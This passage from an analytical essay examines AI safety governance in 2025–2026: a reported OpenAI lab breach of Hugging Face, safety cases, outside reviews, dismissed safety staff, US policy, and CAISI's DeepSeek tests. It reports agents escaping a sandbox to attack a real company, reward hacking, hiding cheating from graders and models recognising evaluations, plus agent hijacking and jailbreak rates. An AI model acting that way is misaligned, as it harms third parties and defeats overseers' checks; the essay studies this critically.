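Stopping a test delays research, so staff had some reason to let it run. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, because of the breach, OpenAI shut down the research model, delayed the release of its Astra model and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. The error is more likely to have been sincere because it harmed OpenAI so badly.

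OpenAI concluded that it should never rely on a single safeguard, that it should monitor its agents' written reasoning, and that it needed one central process for responding to incidents. It admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that it had partly taught the models to get around obstacles in unintended ways, because agents sometimes earned rewards for doing so during training. In one training run, they did this more often over time.

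The test itself made matters worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved.

OpenAI attributed the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its own findings make "rare" doubtful, since unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the test and the habit of getting around obstacles had been growing. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI added that a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the breach happened in OpenAI's laboratory, where those protections were off.

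### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Engineers in several dangerous industries write safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and AI developers and regulators are interested in the method. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that constructing a safety case "is an example of motivated reasoning", which means reasoning towards a particular conclusion rather than towards whichever conclusion is accurate. A developer's safety team may end up trying to show that its model is safe while sincerely believing every step of its argument.

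A team assessing its own company's model might test the model's hacking skills on tasks unlikely to reveal them. Or it might cite a test whose design assumes that the model lacks the ability being assessed, which is close to what OpenAI did with its sandbox.

Small amounts of optimism add up because a safety case rests on many claims. If the conclusion needs every claim to be true, and the claims are independent, then

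confidence in the conclusion = (confidence in each claim)ⁿ

where n is the number of claims. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case with seven parts. To be 95 percent confident in its conclusion, they had to be 99.3 percent confident in each part. Now suppose that a team believes it has reached 99.3 percent, but 97 percent would be more accurate. Its confidence in the conclusion should then be only 81 percent, so the chance of being wrong is 19 percent instead of 5. With 50 parts, even 99.3 percent confidence in each would give only 70 percent overall. (A case with several separate arguments for the same conclusion would do better.)

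One claim in an invented safety case is that a company would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The evidence is a successful rehearsal of the emergency procedure, and the objection is that staff might not follow it under pressure. In the Hugging Face incident, agents reached the internet on 8 July and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. It took until 23 July to shut down nearly all the work that used the research model's family, so a safety case that relied on a seven-day limit would have been wrong.

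On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), examined the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

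Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, the people responsible treated the safety case as paperwork, according to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. But a 30-year record is weaker evidence than it may seem. A fleet with a 5 percent chance each year of losing an aircraft to fire would still have a 21 percent chance of getting through 30 years without such a loss. Aircraft can also become more dangerous with age than their record suggests. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the neglect of ageing among the faults of military safety cases. AI developers have no 30-year record, but they can make a similar mistake if they assume a new model is safe because earlier, less capable models were.

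Haddon-Cave also found "incompetence, complacency and cynicism". Complacent people sincerely believe that all is well, but cynical people may not care whether the document is accurate, which is different from either believing it or lying.

His review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". A new name isn't enough, since Anthropic calls its documents risk reports and critics still find fault with the reports' conclusions. Sujan et al. (2016) mention studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee an industry.

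Barrett and colleagues propose that the team first look for weaknesses in its own argument, then have people from elsewhere in the company attack it, and finally have outsiders do the same. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely cancel out.

The experiments on self-serving bias support only the first step. Listing the weaknesses in their own case helped the business students, but hearing the other side did little for the debaters. Critics may therefore fail to convince the team, in which case someone else will have to decide between them. In a trial, a judge does this. In an AI company, it is usually done by executives, who employ the people defending the model and want to sell it.

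### Outside reviewers

External reviewers sometimes find risks that insiders miss. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

The testing organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the next such review, METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but worried that the model might have recognised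 some of the tests.

In May 2026 METR disagreed more sharply with a February report in which Anthropic had concluded that the risk from AI automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found such surveys unreliable. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all the work itself.

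METR criticised the argument, and the conclusion could still have been right. But later events, including the AI-driven acceleration that Dario Amodei described in September, supported METR's point about speed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern that followed a November METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its work. These events suggest that METR had found a real gap in the argument several months before the consequences became obvious, though they don't prove that the February models were dangerous.

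METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. A company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to give a critical reviewer so much help. But much of the evidence was private, so readers had to trust METR's judgment of it.

Developers also choose when to ask for a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of its risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report. He also complains that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in that report but left its conclusions unchanged. Motivated reasoning might explain this, although Anthropic could also have thought the objections too minor to matter.

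OpenAI has kept closer control over some outside work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work in its offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Six days is very little time to understand millions of records, but with a statement like this, readers at least know that the company didn't secretly remove the worst findings.

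The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models. OpenAI cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly carry out long and complex hacking operations, and said the breach implied that they could do so in the real world. In this case the company accepted the outside result, and the problem was that its sandbox could not withstand what its models could do.

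### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Considering this possibility may not change how a model behaves, but evaluators can't easily tell whether it has.

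Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 tests it is given. If it never suspected it was being tested, evaluators could be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 percent of the time. If it was suspicious in 960 of the tests and evaluators disregard those, they can be equally confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7 percent of the time. A developer that reports all 1,000 results would be telling the truth, but readers would probably think the model is safer than the evidence supports.

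Models can behave badly even when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's agents evidently knew they were taking a test, because they searched for its answers, yet they attacked a real company. They also tried to hide their cheating from the automatic graders, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

When a model suspects that a test situation isn't real, developers can also interpret the results as they please. They can count good behaviour as evidence of safety and dismiss bad behaviour as a product of the model's suspicion. They could avoid this by deciding before the test how to treat cases in which the model becomes suspicious.

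### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust.

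Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the accounts of the three people OpenAI fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but wouldn't put that in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of looking at an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

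In a joint letter on 8 October, they also denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

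OpenAI and Korbak could both be partly right. Employees who work with outside investigators constantly handle confidential material, so they have more chances than most to break a rule, and a company that wanted to remove them could probably find a violation. Knowing whether OpenAI has dismissed other people for the same violations would help, but the company hasn't disclosed what the violations were. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, which also makes his account harder to check.

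METR had published its outside investigation of the breach in August, so the dismissals came too late to suppress it. The three were more worried about future investigations, because they feared that OpenAI would use their departure to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would assess the company's safety work from inside. Their access was narrower than Sam Altman had promised in September, when he said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI can also redact confidential information before the assessors publish.

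OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but agreed that it didn't meet Altman's commitment. The limits could come from a wish to hide problems or from an ordinary concern for trade secrets, so they are weak evidence of why the three researchers lost their jobs. The programme also requires conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These may reduce the risk that assessors will go easy on a company they hope to join, a concern Dave Karpf raised about Anthropic's evaluators.

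Even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing the employees, the dismissals could make its later assessments worse. In April 2025 its testers reported that a model felt wrong, and in May 2026 an internal team noticed agents going where they shouldn't. A company needs employees to report such concerns before they have proof. The three researchers wrote that their colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, OpenAI's leaders will hear less bad news and may sincerely conclude that their models have become safer.

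### Why developers change their safety rules

Developers can change their safety rules because they have learned something or because a rival is catching up. Changes based on evidence are likely to tighten the rules in some cases and loosen them in others, and developers should be able to say what they learned. If competition is the reason, most changes are likely to loosen the rules, especially when a rule is about to delay a product.

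OpenAI's responses to its two failures fit the first explanation. After the flattery update, it promised to let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a release, even when the numbers looked good. After the breach, it tightened security around its tests "at the cost of research velocity". Both changes had a clear cause and slowed the company's work, but the failures were public, so OpenAI would have found it hard to change nothing.

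Competition better explains why Anthropic narrowed its higher threshold for biological weapons. The old wording was vague, and Anthropic may have honestly wanted a rule that was easier to apply. But it could have fixed the wording at any time, and it did so when the old rule was close to requiring stronger safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

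This kind of reasoning depends on marginal risk, which is how much danger a model adds when its competitors are already available. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's August report for considering both marginal risk and the model's total risk. Marginal risk alone can mislead even if every company calculates it correctly. If five companies sell equally dangerous models and a criminal needs only one, withdrawing any single model would change almost nothing. Each company could then truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, although together they had created all of the danger.

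Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies setting these limits at all. They argue that AI developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify looser standards, and have adopted terms such as "safety case" while dropping their engineering meaning. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a persistent critic of the industry. Their argument is more about the industry's general direction than about why any particular revision was made.

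The engineer Chauncey Starr thought that society, not the builders of nuclear power, should decide how much risk to accept from it. He recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Evan Hubinger estimates a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which is about 1 percent a year, or 100 times Starr's limit. Hubinger's estimate covers the whole industry and could be far too high. But AI developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do and do not state an acceptable chance of death, so a company could comply with all of its own thresholds and still exceed a limit like Starr's.

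## How US officials came to play down the risk of advanced AI

In the United States, the federal government would be largely responsible for setting a limit like Starr's for AI. But from January 2025, its leading AI officials mostly argued that the danger was exaggerated. They became more cautious in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. In September, President Trump called AI risk a hoax.

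### From repeal to review

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 can hardly have been Trump's reason, since he acted the day it came out. Transformer reports that the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchases of AI.

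In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" ("Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe). At about the same time, his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November Sacks blamed public dislike of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January he warned that such pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

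Anthropic's Mythos model changed the government's behaviour. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response, while the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model. Officials drafted an order under which developers could choose to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, even suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

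On 21 May Trump postponed the order while technology executives were on their way to the signing. He signed a new version on 2 June, which the White House (2026) published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives the government up to 30 days to assess a model, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The review is still voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that officials can't block a launch. The administration also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft stalled.

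When AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he also belittled Dario Amodei. Yet by November, a White House accord recommended that developers let in outside evaluators.

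| Who changed position | From | To | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administration, April–May 2026 | Removing Biden's rules | Drafting its own review of new models | Anthropic announced Mythos |
| Sacks, May 2026 | Reportedly willing to accept the draft order | Lobbying against it | No new evidence about AI that he is known to have cited |
| Trump, May–June 2026 | Postponing the order | Signing it | Officials had cut the review from 90 days to 30 |
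| Trump, September 2026 | Having signed a safety review | Calling AI risk a hoax | AI executives had asked for a slowdown |

Only the first of these changes clearly followed new evidence of danger.

### Which statements could turn out wrong

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints Sacks's August post in full. The post contains several kinds of claim, some of which can't be tested.

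| Statement | Kind of claim | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models "are clustering around similar performance benchmarks" (Sacks) | Observation | Still roughly true in May 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos |
| Models are "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" (Sacks) | Observation | Less true by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents chose to attack a real company, though they did it to pass a test that people had set |
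| Predictions of mass job loss are "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Sacks) | Forecast without a date | Nobody can score it |
| Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" (Krishnan) | Verdict on other people's forecasts | Most of those forecasts hadn't yet come due |
| Imminent AGI is a "harmful" idea (Krishnan), and competition between developers is "healthy" (Sacks) | Mostly value judgments | Test results alone can't refute them |

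Sacks was attacking the prediction that one model would start improving itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. A well-known version is the scenario *AI 2027*, whose first important step was for AI agents to become very good at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. Sacks declared such predictions wrong more than four months before that deadline.

He also reasoned that the leading companies couldn't keep overtaking one another if a rapid take-off were under way. The overtaking is evidence that no single company is pulling far ahead, but it is little evidence of how fast AI is advancing, because five companies that were all improving very fast would also stay close together.

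METR measures that speed by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and had reached as much as 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Most of this growth came after the two officials said the fear of imminent AGI was wrong.

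They could have seen the problem without METR's later results. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, published that same month, noted that GPT-5 fell exactly on METR's existing trend. So the belief that events had refuted fears of imminent AGI was mistaken by the standard used here. Sacks deserves some credit for adding that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quoted. Krishnan's use of "proven" was less cautious.

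### What other people thought in 2025

Many people outside the government made a similar mistake. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By November 2026 METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The computer scientist Cal Newport also doubted that progress would continue in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that making models bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains, and that companies had turned instead to refining them after their main training.

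Brookings cites a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question was about methods and not dates, and someone could answer that way while expecting new methods to arrive soon. But a busy official could easily take it as a sign that AGI was far off. (Meta is a donor to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its findings.)

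The industry's own behaviour was confusing. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman was eager to say AGI was close at the start of 2025, but by August was saying the term wasn't useful. Transformer blames OpenAI for calling its new model GPT-5. Earlier whole numbers had gone to much larger models, so people expected a leap. When they got a refinement, many concluded that AI was slowing down. METR had also just found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed tidying up before anyone could use it.

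Poor information therefore explains much of what Sacks and Krishnan said in August 2025, but not what Trump said in September 2026. By then, testing with Mythos had found security flaws in the government's own secret systems, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Trump had signed an order to review models for such dangers. Forecasters still disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction, but the hacking danger was not a hoax, and Trump's own administration had confirmed part of it.

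### The phone calls before the signing

The postponement of Trump's AI executive order in May is the best-documented case of people changing an official's mind about AI oversight. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, and earlier that week he had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it.

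According to Kahn, who cites Politico, Sacks told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow companies down, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Someone who took the hacking threat very seriously could still worry about both, since neither objection depends on how dangerous AI is.

METR's doubling time can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay would matter, just as it can for one country's lead over another. With a doubling time of about 110 days, if a company waited 90 days while its rivals kept improving, the rivals' models would end up handling tasks about 1.8 times as long as before. After a 30-day wait, the figure would be about 1.2 times. This is the worst case, because a company could share a model with the government while still testing it itself. A short delay matters much more if AI is advancing quickly, which creates a difficulty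 for anyone who opposes the review because it takes too long.

Musk and Zuckerberg had an interest in fewer checks because their companies build advanced models, but Anthropic and OpenAI had the same interest and supported the draft. In September Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. That seems inconsistent with his lobbying against a voluntary review four months earlier, unless the events of the summer had changed his mind.

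### How industry views reach officials

Two studies look for broader patterns. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded passages of one to six lines by theme. She found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators took up:

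- AI will bring enormous benefits;
- nobody can stop its development;
- American companies building AI are defending American values.

Some of her examples show caveats disappearing. Altman told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed a pause in AI development, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen."

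Other examples don't show senators learning from witnesses. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Both were probably repeating a cliché. Leach also writes that witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, counting ten out of sixteen. Her own list has 21 names, eight of them technology executives. The total reaches ten only if it includes academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who was there to warn about AI.

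The hearings also took place under a Democratic majority, before Trump's officials took office. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". If industry influenced him, it made him think AI was powerful and unstoppable, almost the opposite of Sacks's view.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can bend regulation to their own benefit, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The team found 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, followed by complaints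 about red tape in 15 percent.

The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of articles from the researchers' forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people independently read each of the 100 articles. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

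A deeper problem with using the results to explain officials' beliefs is that one of the 27 mechanisms is "government adopting industry framing", so an official who had always thought that regulation slows innovation could count as captured. Companies can also be marked for either hyping their technology or minimising its risks, so almost anything they say about it could count. Birhane and colleagues state that they can't show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. That is useful evidence of what experts suspect, but it doesn't show whether the influence changed a regulation either.

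### Money and former employers

Transformer documents many links between Trump's AI officials and the industry. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Amazon, Zuckerberg's Meta and Musk's xAI. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology appointee, was a managing director at Scale AI. These links matter most if the officials still stood to gain when they gave their advice. Any shares that Sacks had sold before May 2026 would be weak evidence of a motive for his call to Trump.

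Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, together about 2.5 percent of the $239 million it raised. Altman also gave $1 million, but OpenAI was on the losing side in May. Before the 2024 election, Musk spent about $250 million on groups supporting Trump, according to Birhane and colleagues. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz have since launched a fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Spending on this scale probably gives donors more access to a president, but it is less clear that it determines what he believes.

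Trump's interest in pleasing voters, however, gave him a reason to support testing. The day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI's dangers, released a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute wants such rules itself, so the poll's wording may have favored that answer. But more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved.

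### Distrust of regulation

A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks "hated it" too, and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". This is one anonymous person's account, but it matches what both men say in public. If they privately thought AI was very dangerous and were hiding it to help their friends, we would expect people around them to give a different account.

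Sacks's distrust is also political. In his August post he wrote that the most likely bad outcome from AI was an alliance of corporate and state power, in which companies' safety teams become tools of government censorship. Dean Ball, who left the White House that month, said he often had the impression that Biden's officials saw people worried about catastrophe as "useful idiots" for others who wanted to put a political agenda into AI. Anyone who thinks this way will take a warning about extinction as a political move by their opponents. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the September warnings as overblown or self-serving.

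Sacks opposed regulation throughout, but over ten months his argument moved from the clustering of models to a doomer conspiracy to the danger of licensing. The Air Force's move from a bomber gap to a missile gap looked similar. Someone with a settled distrust of government would behave like this without being dishonest, because each argument would seem to him to support what he already believed.

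Distrust of regulation fits the officials' record better than the other explanations. Poor information made that distrust easier to hold in 2025, and industry money helped its supporters get heard. It can't be the full explanation, since the same administration drew up a review of new models within weeks of seeing Mythos. But hacking threatens national security, an area where people who dislike regulation often accept a large role for government.

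### The case for the officials

By August 2025, US officials had good reasons to discount alarms about AI. OpenAI had feared that GPT-2 would flood the world with fake news, but it didn't. In 2023, many experts signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. The superhuman AI that Blumenthal had warned about hadn't arrived either. These failed predictions show that the people making them couldn't time the danger well, though later predictions could still be right.

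Sacks's fear of licensing is reasonable too. A licence that costs $10 million is a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Once an agency exists, the largest companies can also afford the most lawyers to influence it. Someone with this fear would expect Anthropic and OpenAI to support the May draft, as they did. The argument is weaker against the draft itself, because it was voluntary and covered only the most advanced models, and the executives who helped to stop it ran large companies.

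Some scholars without the officials' political and financial ties also expect AI's effects to come slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of these effects will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly, than on the technology. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which is a reason not to read too much into measurements like METR's.

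Unlike Krishnan, Kapoor and his colleagues don't think events have disproved the more dramatic forecasts. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume this will end in superintelligence. Sacks saw AI's slow effects as a reason to leave the companies alone, whereas Kapoor and his colleagues want governments to use the time to reform institutions and help society withstand AI's harms.

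## Two US government findings against AI developers: DeepSeek and Anthropic

The administration played down the dangers of AI in general, but it also made findings against two AI developers. In September 2025, the Commerce Department reported security risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In March 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Each department had a possible motive besides security. The administration wanted the world to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI, and the Defense Department was in a contract dispute with Anthropic.

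### DeepSeek's test results

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tested DeepSeek's models because Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate leading Chinese ones. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, gives these main results:

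| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less, on average, for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's model answered 94% of malicious requests, the American models 8% |
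| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

In agent hijacking, an attacker tries to divert an AI agent from its user's task. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. Jailbreaking means getting around a model's safeguards, in this case with a common technique.

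For both security results, CAISI used R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so it didn't widen the gap by picking a weak one. The jailbreaking gap is also too wide to blame on small choices in the test's design. But the jailbreaking result may matter less than the hijacking result. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a criminal can retrain one to ignore its safeguards instead of jailbreaking it, whereas hijacking harms the person using the agent.

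The hijacking result would be more useful with a baseline. If the American models followed 1 malicious instruction in 100, DeepSeek's agents followed 12 in 100. If the American models followed 1 in 1,000, DeepSeek's agents followed 12 in 1,000, a rate that a careful business might accept.

The choice of American models also limits the comparison. They came from only two companies, with none from Google, Meta or xAI, so the results can't show that American models in general are safer. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which anyone can download, like DeepSeek's models. But NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreaking figure for the American models, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is specific to DeepSeek and how much comes from the difference between downloadable models and those kept on a company's servers.

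CAISI's political test covered only the Chinese government's narratives. It is good evidence that DeepSeek's models favour those narratives, which is unsurprising given China's censorship rules. To find out whether the models are more misleading about politics overall, CAISI would also have had to test for other governments' narratives, including the US government's.

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests on the same DeepSeek models, but outsiders can't repeat the private ones. Keeping tests private is still useful because it stops developers from training their models on the answers.

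### What the Commerce Secretary added

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's results support only part of this. The largest performance gap was a little over 20 percent, which is substantial but hardly domination. CAISI also tested one Chinese company, so its results are not evidence about AI from other foreign countries, such as France or Canada.

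NIST's own headings also lean against DeepSeek. Under a heading that says DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American "models", NIST gives evidence about only one American model. NIST also lists adoption among the ways DeepSeek lags, while warning that downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. Low adoption isn't a security weakness, and it would make any security weakness less harmful.

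News coverage tended to mix the test results with the sales pitch. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported them together with Lutnick's warning. By the standard used here, there was strong support for the belief that these DeepSeek models were less secure than the American models tested, but not for the belief that foreign AI as such is dangerous.

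### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

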